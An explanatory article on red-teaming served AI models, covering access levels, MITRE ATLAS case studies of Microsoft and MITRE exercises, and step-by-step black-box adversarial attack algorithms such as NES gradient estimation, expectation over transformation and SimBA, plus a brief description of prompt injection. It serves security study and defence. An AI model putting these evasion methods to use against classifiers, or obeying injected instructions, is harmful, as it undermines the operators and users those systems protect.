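# Red-team exercises on publicly served AI products: adversarial inputs and model access

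## What is a red-team exercise on an AI service, and what can the tester see?

A red-team exercise is an authorised test of a whole working system in which a team imitates an attacker, or an ordinary user who runs into a failure. On an AI service, the team usually works from outside, sending in images, files or sentences and studying what comes back. The target is then a *served model*, which outsiders use through an app, a device or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program calls another) without receiving its internals. A *query* is one input to the service and the answer it returns.

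Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security holes and ways to fool classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) count more than 80 operations by October 2024, covering over 100 products that generate text, images or other content. A team's approach depends heavily on how much of the model it can see, which ranges from every number inside the model to only a yes-or-no result, such as whether a gate opens.

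### Red teams, penetration tests and benchmarks

The term "red team" is older than its use in AI. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes in order to assess its overall security. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry adds that the group playing the adversary is "authorized and organized" to do so, which distinguishes it from a real attacker. The *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry is looser, requiring only a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers.

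A penetration test is narrower than a red-team exercise. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, describes penetration testers as skilled people who search a system, or single components of it, for vulnerabilities that an adversary could exploit, within set limits of time and resources. According to a further passage reproduced by ATO Pathways, a red-team exercise also tests how well the organisation defends itself, including against deception by email or telephone. With an image-recognition service, a penetration tester might look for an unprotected server. A red team might instead alter a photograph until the service mislabels it, then wait to see whether anyone at the company notices.

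A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming is different, because a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. For example, newer language models seemed persuasive enough to help a scammer, so the team connected one to speech software to test whether it could run a spoken scam from start to finish.

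Teams now automate much of their red teaming, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that the automated form is hard to tell from safety benchmarking. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects that people use the term for every kind of AI testing when it names a single phase. The distinction between red teaming and benchmarking matters most when a team reports an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal under a stated test. A red team that picks its own targets and changes its method along the way can show that a failure exists, but its success rate does not show how often ordinary users would meet that failure or whether a rival product is safer.

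### How outsiders reach a model

Companies serve models in three main ways: through a cloud API, inside a finished product, or on a device at the customer's site.

With a cloud API, the customer's program sends an input to the provider's computers and receives a structured answer. The tester sees only the fields the provider chose to return, which often include numbers, and can automate the queries. The provider can log, bill or block every query. Many applications rely on the same model behind one API, and MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) warns that a weakness in that model may appear in all of them. ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack techniques, defences and case studies for AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

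In a finished product, the model sits behind other software. An email filter or a shop's chatbot may check the input before the model receives it and trim the answer afterwards, so the tester sees the combined effect and cannot easily tell which part produced a result. Products can also expose more than their makers intended. In one ATLAS case, Proofpoint's email protection system left the model's scores in the headers of the messages it handled, and researchers at Silent Break Security collected the scores by sending many emails through the system.

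A device with a model on board, such as a camera that recognises faces, gives the customer a copy of the model's file. Whether the customer can read the file depends on how well the manufacturer protected it. Protection on phones can be weak. Researchers downloaded apps from the Google Play store, unpacked them with a publicly available tool and obtained the complete models, though in compiled form. An attacker with such a copy can prepare and test an attack offline, where the model's owner has little chance of noticing. MITRE adds that an attack that succeeds in this test may work against every device that runs the same model.

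Some products run partly on the user's computer and partly on a server. In a 2021 case, Kaspersky's antivirus software measured certain properties of each file on the user's computer and sent the measurements to a classifier in the cloud. The classifier was hidden, but Kaspersky's researchers worked out from the local software which properties mattered and used that knowledge to get most of their modified malware files past the detector.

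### The ladder of access

Security researchers classify a tester's access as *white-box*, *black-box* or *grey-box*. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and its parameters (the numbers set during training). *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses a strict definition that also includes knowledge of the training data. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read answers. Grey-box access is anything in between.

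White-, grey- and black-box access correspond roughly to different roles. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical white-box investigator is the model's owner. A company that deploys somebody else's model has grey-box access, so it can see its own logs, instructions and records of tool use but not the model's parameters. An outside regulator starts with black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the practice and found that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often had only black-box access too.

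Specialists disagree about where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins, so the same API can be classified differently in different papers. Vassilev and colleagues call access black-box even when the service returns a probability along with its answer. Charnock and colleagues classify access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next words, as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) does the same for sampling probabilities.

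It is clearer to describe a tester's access by what the service returns. With *score access*, the service returns its answer with confidence numbers; with *label-only access*, it returns only the answer. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) drew these finer distinctions for image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* and matched them to commercial services of the time. The three middle rows of the table come from those services.

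| What the tester sees | Everyday example | What a small change to the input reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Full internals | A language model such as Qwen or DeepSeek, downloaded and run on one's own machine | Its exact effect on every output, by calculation |
| A score for every class | Clarifai's filter for images unsuitable for work, which returned a probability | Whether each class became more or less likely |
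| Scores for a few top classes | Google Cloud Vision, which returned up to ten labels with confidence scores | Movement among the listed classes only |
| A bare label | Google Photos, which tagged pictures without any numbers | Nothing, until a label changes |
| Only the product's behaviour | An identity check that lets an applicant through or turns them away | Nothing, until the product acts differently |

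The examples do not fit the rows exactly. Developers who release a model's parameters seldom release all the training data, so under the strict NIST definition even a downloaded model usually gives only grey-box access. Google's confidence scores did not add up to one, and the company published no list of the labels its service could return. Google Photos listed its tags in order, which gives a tester slightly more information than a label alone.

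If the provider charges for queries, the tester's budget is a further limit at any level of access. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, and Ilyas and colleagues calculated that an attack needing a million queries would cost $2,400.

Attackers can succeed with the lowest level of access, without seeing the system's scores. ATLAS includes the case of a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and collected at least $3.4 million. He got past the automated identity check of the company ID.me by wearing the same wig in his selfie as in the photograph on a forged driving licence.

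### What counts as an adversarial example

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer, often by a change that people do not notice. For images the definition is exact. Treat an image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel; a colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels is then a list of 270,000 numbers. Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to x, and y for the correct label. The attacker looks for a second image x′, also with values between 0 and 1, that stays close to x:

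|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i in the list

and that the model gets wrong in one of two ways:

- untargeted: f(x′) ≠ y, so any wrong label will do;
- targeted: f(x′) = t, where t is a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

The number ε (epsilon) is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Ilyas and colleagues set it at 0.05, so a value of 0.50 may end up anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. All 270,000 values may change at once. On the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files, each value can change by at most 12 steps up or down.

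An untargeted attack on a photograph of a cat succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, such as "dog" or "sofa", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the label the attacker chose, such as "teapot". The targeted goal is therefore harder to achieve, and success rates for the two goals are not comparable.

The budget is a rough proxy for what people notice. Turning a single black pixel white changes its values by 1, which exceeds any budget below 1, though hardly anyone would spot it. Researchers also use other measures, such as the number of values changed. The definition is looser still outside images, because a word cannot change by 0.05 and a malicious program must still run after the attacker alters it.

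How the tester searches for the adversarial example x′ depends on their level of access. A tester with full access to the model's internals can calculate and follow the gradient, which shows how strongly and in which direction each pixel value affects the model's output. A tester who can only send queries can run a *perturbation loop*, a program that repeatedly alters an input, queries the model and uses the answer to choose the next alteration. The tester can also work on a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the target that the tester controls. This works only if there is *transfer*, meaning that the adversarial example also succeeds on a model other than the one used to make it. To get a good surrogate, the tester may use *model extraction*, which recovers a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers.

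Language models are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, which doesn't require an attacker to calculate changes to pixels. The attacker puts instructions in text or images, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. In a typical case, an email assistant obeys a line hidden in an incoming message.

### How ATLAS records an attack

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The partners wrote the matrix for security analysts, so they copied the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. They started with attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against production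 systems.

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. The May 2026 release had about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Much of the new material concerns language models and AI agents, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, and MITRE now publishes monthly. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, of which 14 have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI.

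A tactic is the purpose of one stage of an attack, and a technique is the method that serves it. Each case study consists of ordered steps, and each step has one tactic, one technique and a sentence or two on what happened. The entry for Microsoft's exercise of February 2020 on a product for "edge" devices, for instance, has five. The case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, takes four:

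1. AI Model Access: users reached the model by sending it messages.
2. Initial Access: their messages became part of its training data.
3. Persistence: by repeating abusive language they skewed that data.
4. Impact: the bot began to abuse other people unprompted.

MITRE also marks every case as an "Exercise" or an "Incident". Tay is an incident, as is a fraud in which two people in China fooled a tax office's face recognition and collected $77 million. The Microsoft edge test is an exercise. The "Exercise" label covers more than authorised red-team exercises. MITRE applies it to the case of a man who, on his own initiative, probed MathGPT, a public mathematics app, obtained its secret API key, made it hang, and then reported the flaws to its makers.

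Each technique has its own rating for the strength of the evidence: "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" if real attackers have used it. In the 2026.07 release, optimising an adversarial example through queries alone is rated "Demonstrated", and altering an input by hand is rated "Realized".

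## What did the first published exercises do, step by step?

The Threat Matrix of October 2020, the forerunner of ATLAS, included three exercises by Microsoft's and MITRE's red teams. Microsoft's teams disrupted an internal cloud service and made an image model misread a picture. MITRE's team fooled a commercial face identification service with a printed pattern.

MITRE dates all three exercises to 2020, and there is little public evidence about them. The ATLAS records list five, eight and ten steps and have no references. The matrix's original *Case Studies Page* describes the same events in slightly different words and gives "None" as the source for each. Only the cloud exercise has a fuller account, from a Microsoft researcher who took part, and that account conflicts with the ATLAS record on an important point.

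### Microsoft's edge product

An edge product runs AI on hardware close to where the data arises, such as a camera on a factory floor, instead of sending everything to a data centre. In February 2020 Microsoft's Azure red team tested a new product of this kind (case AML.CS0011). The team took five steps:

1. It gathered information about the target model.
2. It identified and obtained a publicly available base model.
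3. It sent queries to "the publicly available version of the ML model" and analysed the answers.
4. It built an automated system that kept altering an image until the model gave wrong answers, with changes too small for people to notice.
5. It fed the altered image to "the ML model", which misclassified it.

Step 4 is a perturbation loop, but it is unclear which model it ran on. MITRE describes the queries in step 3 as going to a public version of the product's model, and the loop may have run on that version too. "The ML model" in step 5 could be either the public version or the one inside the product.

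Developers usually adapt a base model. If Microsoft had put the public model into its product unchanged, an image that fooled the public model should also have fooled the product's model. If Microsoft had trained the model further, the team would have had to test the image on the product to learn whether it still worked, because adversarial examples do not always transfer between models.

The *Case Studies Page* describes "Offline evasion, followed by online evasion of the targeted product", a detail missing from today's ATLAS record. This means fooling a copy first and then the live system. The team therefore probably ran its loop on the public version and then showed the finished image to the product, but neither text describes that final test. By contrast, an early draft of the *Case Studies Page* states that a Bosch team testing one of the company's own edge systems replayed its adversarial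 examples through the system's sensor interface.

Running the loop against the product would have sent it a series of slightly altered images, a pattern that a monitoring system could look for. Defenders would have had no such warning if the loop ran on a public copy.

It is also unclear how much of the public model the team could see. MITRE classifies step 4 as black-box optimisation, but a team that has downloaded a model can usually read its internals. The public version may have been served through an API, or the team may have treated a downloaded copy as a black box to imitate an outsider. The record also does not show whether the answers contained scores or only labels.

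MITRE doesn't give the query count, success rate or perturbation budget that another team would need to judge or repeat the work. It describes the change only as "unnoticeable to the human eye" and doesn't say how anyone checked this. It mentions a single original image, so the team may have succeeded on one picture or on hundreds. MITRE also doesn't say in what form the image reached the model. Pearce, who led Microsoft's AI red team, and Severi warned in their talk *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* that saving an altered image as a JPEG can ruin the attack, because the compression changes the pixels again.

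The record does not name the product or mention a fix. AVID's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the ATLAS description and identifies the system only as "New Microsoft AI Product". The exercise is therefore evidence that a loop found at least one image that fooled at least one model, probably including the one in the product, but it does not show how easily the loop found it.

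### Two accounts of the Azure exercise

In case AML.CS0010, the team set out to disrupt an internal service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. According to MITRE, the team gathered information about the target model, entered the network with a valid account, and found the model file and the training data. It then copied both out of the network by conventional hacking and used the stolen model offline to craft inputs that the model would get wrong. Finally, it submitted these inputs to the live service through an exposed API to check that they worked, then replayed them to achieve its goal.

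MITRE leaves out what the service did and what a misleading input looked like. Those details come from Hyrum Anderson, then principal architect of Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, who presented the lessons of a Microsoft exercise at a security conference in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021). Dark Reading reported the talk in *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*.

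The target was a web portal where people requested computing resources. A machine-learning model behind the portal decided which physical computer would host each new virtual machine or container (a packaged program that shares a computer with others). The red team began with working credentials, assuming that a real attacker could get them by phishing or from an employee who reused a password. Once inside, the team found that anyone could read the training data and key pieces of the model's data-collection process.

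With that material the team built its own version of the model. Anderson called it a "poor man's" replica, probably not identical to the production model but good enough to test attacks on. The team preferred to work offline because it did not know what logging and monitoring Microsoft had on the real one.

The adversarial example in this exercise was a request for resources. Cloud operators often promise customers more capacity than a computer has, because customers rarely use their full allowance at the same moment. Suppose the model places eight customers on a computer with 16 processors and each is entitled to four. Half the processors sit idle if customers use one each on average, but if five customers use all four at once, they need 20 processors and everyone on the computer slows down. The red team used its replica to find requests that would reliably lead the model to overfill a computer.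 It then logged in through a different account, submitted such requests, and ran programs that used as much processor time and memory as they could. The other containers on the same computer lost service.

The talk and the ATLAS record very probably describe the same exercise. In both, a Microsoft red team prepares an attack on an internal service offline, then disrupts the service. But MITRE says the team took the model file itself, and therefore classifies the offline work as white-box, while Anderson says the team had readable data and a rebuilt approximation of the model.

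The older *Case Studies Page* falls between the two versions. According to its entry, the team found the model file and training data through a valid account, but the entry does not mention copying them out of the network. In a later interview on Security Unlocked's *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), Anderson recalled an early engagement, parts of which had become public. He said colleagues from the Azure red team located the machine-learning model, he broke it, and they completed the operation. He did not name the target or describe what they had found, so the interview does not resolve the conflict.

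Anderson's account of the replica deserves more weight because he took part, he gave a reason for working offline, and a team that already held the production model would have had little use for an inferior copy. MITRE may have shortened "training data and pieces of the pipeline" to "model and data" in its summary. Anderson may also have simplified the story for a public audience, or the team may have obtained the model file at some other stage.

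The discrepancy affects what defenders can learn from the exercise. If the team had the real model file, it could have known in advance how the model would treat any request, but with a replica it could only predict this and had to test each prediction on the live system, where monitoring might catch it. Protecting the model file would have stopped the attack in the ATLAS record, but not the one in the talk, which started from training data that too many people could read.

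### MITRE's printed patch

MITRE's red team set out to make a commercial face identification service return a particular wrong name (case AML.CS0012). This kind of service compares a face with a list of enrolled people and returns the name of the best match, whereas the identity check on a phone only checks whether a face belongs to one claimed person.

After gathering information about the model, the team used a valid account to access the service and its API. It then sent queries and read the answers to learn which identities the model could return. A targeted attack needs this list because the attacker can only target an identity that the model can return.

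The team did not have the service's model, so it collected representative open-source data and used it to train a surrogate, which MITRE calls a proxy. It used the surrogate to design an adversarial patch, a pattern confined to one part of the scene. A patch can be plainly visible, unlike the faint, image-wide changes in the Microsoft edge exercise, because the attacker limits the area changed rather than how much each pixel changes. The team printed the patch and placed it in the physical environment, and the service returned the wrong identity the team intended.

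The description of the last step is vague. The *Case Studies Page* says the team included the patch "in the input stream" through an exposed API. Together with the ATLAS steps, this suggests that a camera filmed the scene with the printed patch in it and the team sent the pictures to the service. Neither text says whether a person wore the patch, held it or stood beside it. Both also omit the size of the patch, the number of enrolled people, the number of attempts and the name of the service. The early draft has only "TBD" for this exercise.

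### Optimising one pattern for many views

A printed pattern has to work despite changes in camera angle and lighting and slight colour errors from the printer, none of which affect a digital image. An image tuned to fool a model in one exact form often stops working after such changes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tested this by printing altered images and photographing them. Images made by repeated small refinements stopped working more often than images made by a cruder, faster method, probably because the refinements relied on subtler alterations that the photograph destroyed.

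MITRE's team dealt with the problem using *expectation over transformation*, a method that optimises a pattern over many simulated views at once. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. An ordinary white-box attack searches for the altered picture x′ that maximises log P(t | x′), the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the chosen wrong label t, while keeping x′ close to the original x.

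For the printed version, let v be a random change of view, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, and let v(x′) be the picture as the camera would then record it. The attacker now maximises an average over many such views:

average over v of [ log P(t | v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x)) ]

Here d measures how different the altered and original pictures look under the same view, and the number λ sets how heavily visible differences count against the pattern. Athalye and colleagues measured d in a colour space designed so that equal distances look roughly equal to people. The computer then repeats four steps:

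1. Draw a batch of random views.
2. Apply each view to the current pattern.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the average score.
4. Change the pattern slightly in the direction that raises the score, keep all values between 0 and 1, and start again with new views.

An invented example shows why the average matters. Suppose someone wants a model to classify a printed picture of a cat as a teapot, and tests two patterns from the front, at a tilt and in dim light. Pattern A gives "teapot" a probability of 0.99 from the front but only 0.01 in each of the other views. Pattern B gives it 0.60 in all three. An ordinary attack, which uses only the front view, would rank A higher. Expectation over transformation averages the natural logarithms of the probabilities across the views, which gives about −3.07 for A and −0.51 for B. If both patterns are equally noticeable, it would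 rank B higher because B still works when the view changes.

Athalye and colleagues first tried the method in simulation. They altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a randomly chosen wrong label, and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, brightness, noise and shift. On average, the classifier returned the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of the views. For three-dimensional objects, they included rendering the object from different angles in the simulated views and optimised its surface colours, averaging over 40 poses at a time. Across 200 simulated objects, the average fell to 83.4%, and the rate was far lower for some objects.

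They then added camera noise, lighting changes and the printer's colour errors to the simulation, and printed two objects in colour. They took 100 photographs of each object from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and gave it another wrong label in 16. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and gave it another wrong label in 31. Without the altered colours, it had recognised both objects every time.

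Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of views a pattern must survive, the larger the change it generally needs. An image that must withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees can stay closer to the original than one that must also withstand shifting and rescaling. A simulation also cannot include everything. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) surveys a decade of this work and describes later methods that deal separately with changing distance, uneven lighting and faulty printing. One attack it covers depends on how a particular camera's shutter scans the scene, and therefore on that camera's settings.

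Athalye and colleagues tested photographs of their objects on the same classifier they had used to design them, and they could read that classifier's internals. MITRE's patch had to keep working when it moved from simulated views to a real scene, and also when it moved from the surrogate to a commercial model whose internals the team had never seen. The turtle's 82% therefore can't be used to estimate how often the patch worked, and MITRE published no figure of its own.

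### Access at each stage

All three teams did their main search away from the live target, if the likely reading of the edge exercise is right. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft described a common pattern on Security Unlocked's *Unpacking the New ML Threat Matrix* (2021), in which attackers query a system until they can copy its model, attack the copy, and then use the results on the original. None of the three teams is on record as having copied a model this way. They got their stand-in models from a public release, from internal files or data, and from open-source data.

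| Stage | Edge product | Azure service, ATLAS version | Azure service, talk version | Face identification service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Nothing beyond reconnaissance recorded | Valid account on the network | Credentials assumed from the start | Valid account with the service |
| Material obtained | Public base model | Model file and training data | Readable training data and parts of the data collection | List of identities, through the API; open-source data |
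| Model used for the search | Public version, probably | The stolen model | A home-made replica | A surrogate trained on open-source data |
| Access to the live target | Not described | Exposed API | Resource portal, through a second account | API and the physical scene |
| Recorded result | Misclassified image | Disrupted service | Overloaded computer, other containers lost service | Chosen wrong identity |

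The Azure exercise relied mostly on ordinary security gaps. In either version, the team needed a login it should not have had and files it should not have been able to read. Only the search for misleading requests required knowledge of machine learning, and the final overload was a conventional denial-of-service attack. AVID's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* (2023) accordingly lists the case as a software vulnerability as well as an information leak and an adversarial example. AVID does not list the edge case as a software vulnerability.

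The other two exercises depended less on such gaps. A valid account on a commercial face service may be only what any paying customer receives, and MITRE does not explain how its team got one. An API that reveals the enrolled names gives away useful information, but returning names is also the service's purpose. For the edge product, the *Case Studies Page* lists reconnaissance as the only conventional technique. The base model was already public, so stricter passwords would not have kept the team from it.

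Anderson concluded from the Microsoft exercise that access control and permissions were still the most important protection for machine-learning systems. Dark Reading reported that he also wanted companies to add sanity checks, such as a rule that stops a model from overfilling a computer whatever the model predicts. Such a rule limits the damage even when an attacker finds a request that misleads the model.

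Will Pearce, who led Microsoft's AI red team in 2021, saw the same gaps in other systems too. In the Security Unlocked episode *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, he said that the model is a small part of a larger system, that engineers sometimes leave passwords or keys in the code they deploy, and that many machine-learning systems keep no security logs. Writing a new script for every attack took too long, so Pearce had also turned his collection of attack scripts into Counterfit, a free tool that runs published attack algorithms against many kinds of models.

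A later Microsoft team used no adversarial algorithms and played an attacker who had conventional hacking skills but knew nothing about attacking AI. Microsoft reported in 2023 that the exercise covered poorly encrypted endpoints, misconfigured workspaces and storage accounts that gave too many people access to models and training data. The team also hid malicious code inside a model file, so an engineer who downloaded and loaded the model would also have run the code.

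## How does an automated loop find an image that fools a classifier?

A perturbation loop tries slightly different versions of an image and builds on whichever brings the model closer to a mistake. MITRE does not name the algorithm that Microsoft's team ran in the edge exercise, but researchers have published many algorithms of this kind, which need only the target model's answers. A loop may need anywhere from a dozen to several million queries for one image, depending on what the answers contain and which mistake the attacker wants.

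### Measuring a gradient through queries

A tester who cannot see inside the model can't calculate the gradient, but can measure it one pixel value at a time. The tester makes a pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compares the scores for "cat". If the brighter version scores higher, darkening the pixel makes "cat" less likely.

Measuring every value separately takes too long. A 299 by 299 pixel colour image has 268,203 values, so testing each one in both directions takes 536,406 queries for one estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues instead used natural evolution strategies (NES), a technique that changes all the values at once with random noise.

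Write F(x) for the score that the model gives to some label on image x. Let u be a noise pattern with one random number for each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let σ (sigma) be a small number that scales the noise down. The tester sends two queries, one with the scaled noise added to the image and one with it subtracted. The difference between the two scores gives the slope in the direction of u:

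[F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] / 2σ ≈ g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + g_d u_d

Here g₁ to g_d are the entries of the gradient, which the tester wants to know, and d is the number of pixel values. A single pair of queries gives only their weighted sum. To isolate g₁, the tester multiplies the sum by u₁ and averages the result over many noise patterns. The first term becomes g₁u₁², and u₁² averages 1. Every other term contains a product of two independent random numbers, such as u₂u₁, which averages 0. Only g₁ is left. The same argument works at every position, so the whole gradient can be estimated at once:

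estimate of g = average over u of ( [F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] / 2σ ) · u

This paired form comes from Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the same work. The loop then repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of noise patterns, and query the model with each one added and subtracted.
2. Multiply each pattern by its score difference and average the results.
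3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and move every pixel value by the same small step in the direction that helps the attack.
4. Clip the image, so that no value lies more than ε from the original, below 0 or above 1.
5. Stop if the model now gives the label the attacker wants.

Step 3 discards the sizes of the slopes because the perturbation budget applies to each pixel value separately. Even a value with little influence can move by the full ε, so the attacker may as well move it.

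Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and used 50 queries per estimate, or 25 noise patterns. With so few patterns for 268,203 values, the estimate is very rough. The cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, should be around √(25/268,203), or 0.01. Barely more than half the signs will be right. The loop still makes progress because the errors differ from round to round and largely cancel, while the correct part adds up.

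### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two grey pixels, a and b, and a model calculates the probability of "cat" as

p(cat) = sigmoid(4a − 2b)

The sigmoid function turns any number z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which equals 0.5 when z is 0. Both pixels start at 0.5, so z is 1 and p(cat) is about 0.731. The tester, who can't see the formula, wants to push p(cat) below 0.5, where the model stops answering "cat".

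With only two pixels, the tester can probe them one at a time. Changing a to 0.6 gives a probability of 0.802, and changing it to 0.4 gives 0.646, so the slope is (0.802 − 0.646)/0.2, or about 0.78. The same test on b gives 0.690 and 0.769, a slope of about −0.39. The signs are (+, −), so to make "cat" less likely, the tester lowers a and raises b by 0.05 each, checks the new image, and probes again.

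| Step | Image (a, b) | p(cat) | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.731 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.668 | 5 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.599 | 10 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.65) | 0.525 | 15 |
| 4 | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.450 | 20 |

The attack takes 16 probes and 4 checks. Changing both pixels at once, in two different patterns, and averaging the estimates would have produced the same signs. The pattern (1, 1), scaled by 0.1, gives a slope of 0.39 and so an estimate of (0.39, 0.39), which has the wrong sign for b. The pattern (1, −1) gives a slope of 1.17 and an estimate of (1.17, −1.17). The average of the two estimates is (0.78, −0.39), which matches the result of probing each pixel separately.

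Each pixel had to change by 0.2, which anybody would notice. With a budget of 0.05, the clipping rule would have held the image at step 1, where the model still classifies it as "cat" with a probability of 0.668.

### Why a large image needs less change per pixel

In the example, moving both pixels by ε in the right directions lowers z by (4 + 2) × ε, so lowering z from 1 to 0 takes an ε of 1/6, or about 0.17. A larger model might add up 270,000 pixel values in the same way, each with a weight of only +0.001 or −0.001. Each value has thousands of times less influence than pixel a had, but the sizes of the weights add up to 270, so an ε of 1/270, or about 0.0037, is enough to lower z by 1. That is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file.

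The total reaches 270 × ε only if every value moves in the right direction. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.5 × ε. A model can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly but misclassify an adversarial image whose pixels have changed no more. Real classifiers do not simply add up pixels, so the figures only illustrate the principle. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Guo, Gardner and colleagues cite theoretical work to suggest that adversarial examples are probably unavoidable for classifiers with so many input values, whatever their design.

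### When the service returns less than a full set of scores

NES needs a score to compare. An attacker who wants a model to label a photograph of a cat as "teapot" has nothing to work with if the service returns only its top few labels and "teapot" is not among them. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from the other end, with a photograph that the model already labels "teapot":

1. Clip the teapot photograph so that every value lies within 0.5 of the cat photograph. Much of the teapot is still visible.
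2. Use NES to estimate which changes raise the "teapot" score, and take a step.
3. Tighten the limit slightly, which makes the picture look more like the cat.
4. If "teapot" drops off the list, go back and try a smaller step. If even the smallest step fails, loosen the limit again and tighten it more slowly from then on.

The loop ends when the limit has come down to 0.05 and "teapot" is the top label. By then the picture looks like the cat.

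An attacker with label-only access gets no score and has to build a substitute. Ilyas and colleagues based theirs on robustness to noise. They made 50 copies of the current image, changed each value in each copy by a random amount of up to 0.001, and checked how the model labelled the copies. If the service returns a single label, the substitute score is effectively the share of copies labelled "teapot". An image that keeps the label in 45 of 50 copies is probably further from the decision boundary (where the model's label changes) than one that keeps it in 30. The attacker can then run the same loop as before, using this share as the score.

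They tested all three attacks on Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, with an ε of 0.05. The attack that used all the scores succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 rounds of 50. The attack that used only the top label and its score succeeded on 93.6% with a median of 49,624 queries. The label-only attack, which they ran on 100 images, succeeded on 90% with a median of 2.7 million queries.

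The last increase, from 49,624 queries to 2.7 million, is about 54-fold because each substitute score takes 50 queries where a real score takes one. At Clarifai's price at the time, the median attack with full scores would have cost about $22 and the median label-only attack about $6,500.

A median doesn't show how many queries the difficult images need. In the 2017 version, an attack with access to all the scores had the same 99.2% success rate but needed a mean of 24,780 queries, more than twice the later median. Attacks also take more queries when the altered image has to meet extra requirements. When Ilyas and colleagues combined NES with expectation over transformation, so that the image would survive rotations of up to 30 degrees, they needed a mean of 3.78 million queries per image, even with twice the perturbation budget.

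Many of the queries are needed because the image must look unchanged. Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, dropped that requirement and started from a plain grey square. Using the same estimator on the same classifier, they reached the chosen label every time, in an average of 1,701 queries. Dropping the requirement explains only part of the saving, because they also reduced queries by altering one small region and tiling it across the image. The resulting patterned grey picture is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, but it would be enough for an attacker who only has to get some image past a check.

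### Simpler searches that use scores

Later methods did not estimate the gradient. Guo and colleagues reasoned that if the boundary is close, an attacker does not need to choose the direction towards it very carefully. Their attack, SimBA, picks a random direction, such as one colour of one pixel, and adds a small amount. If the score for the correct label falls, the attack keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that also fails, it moves on to another direction. It never uses the same direction twice. Adding often works, so each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

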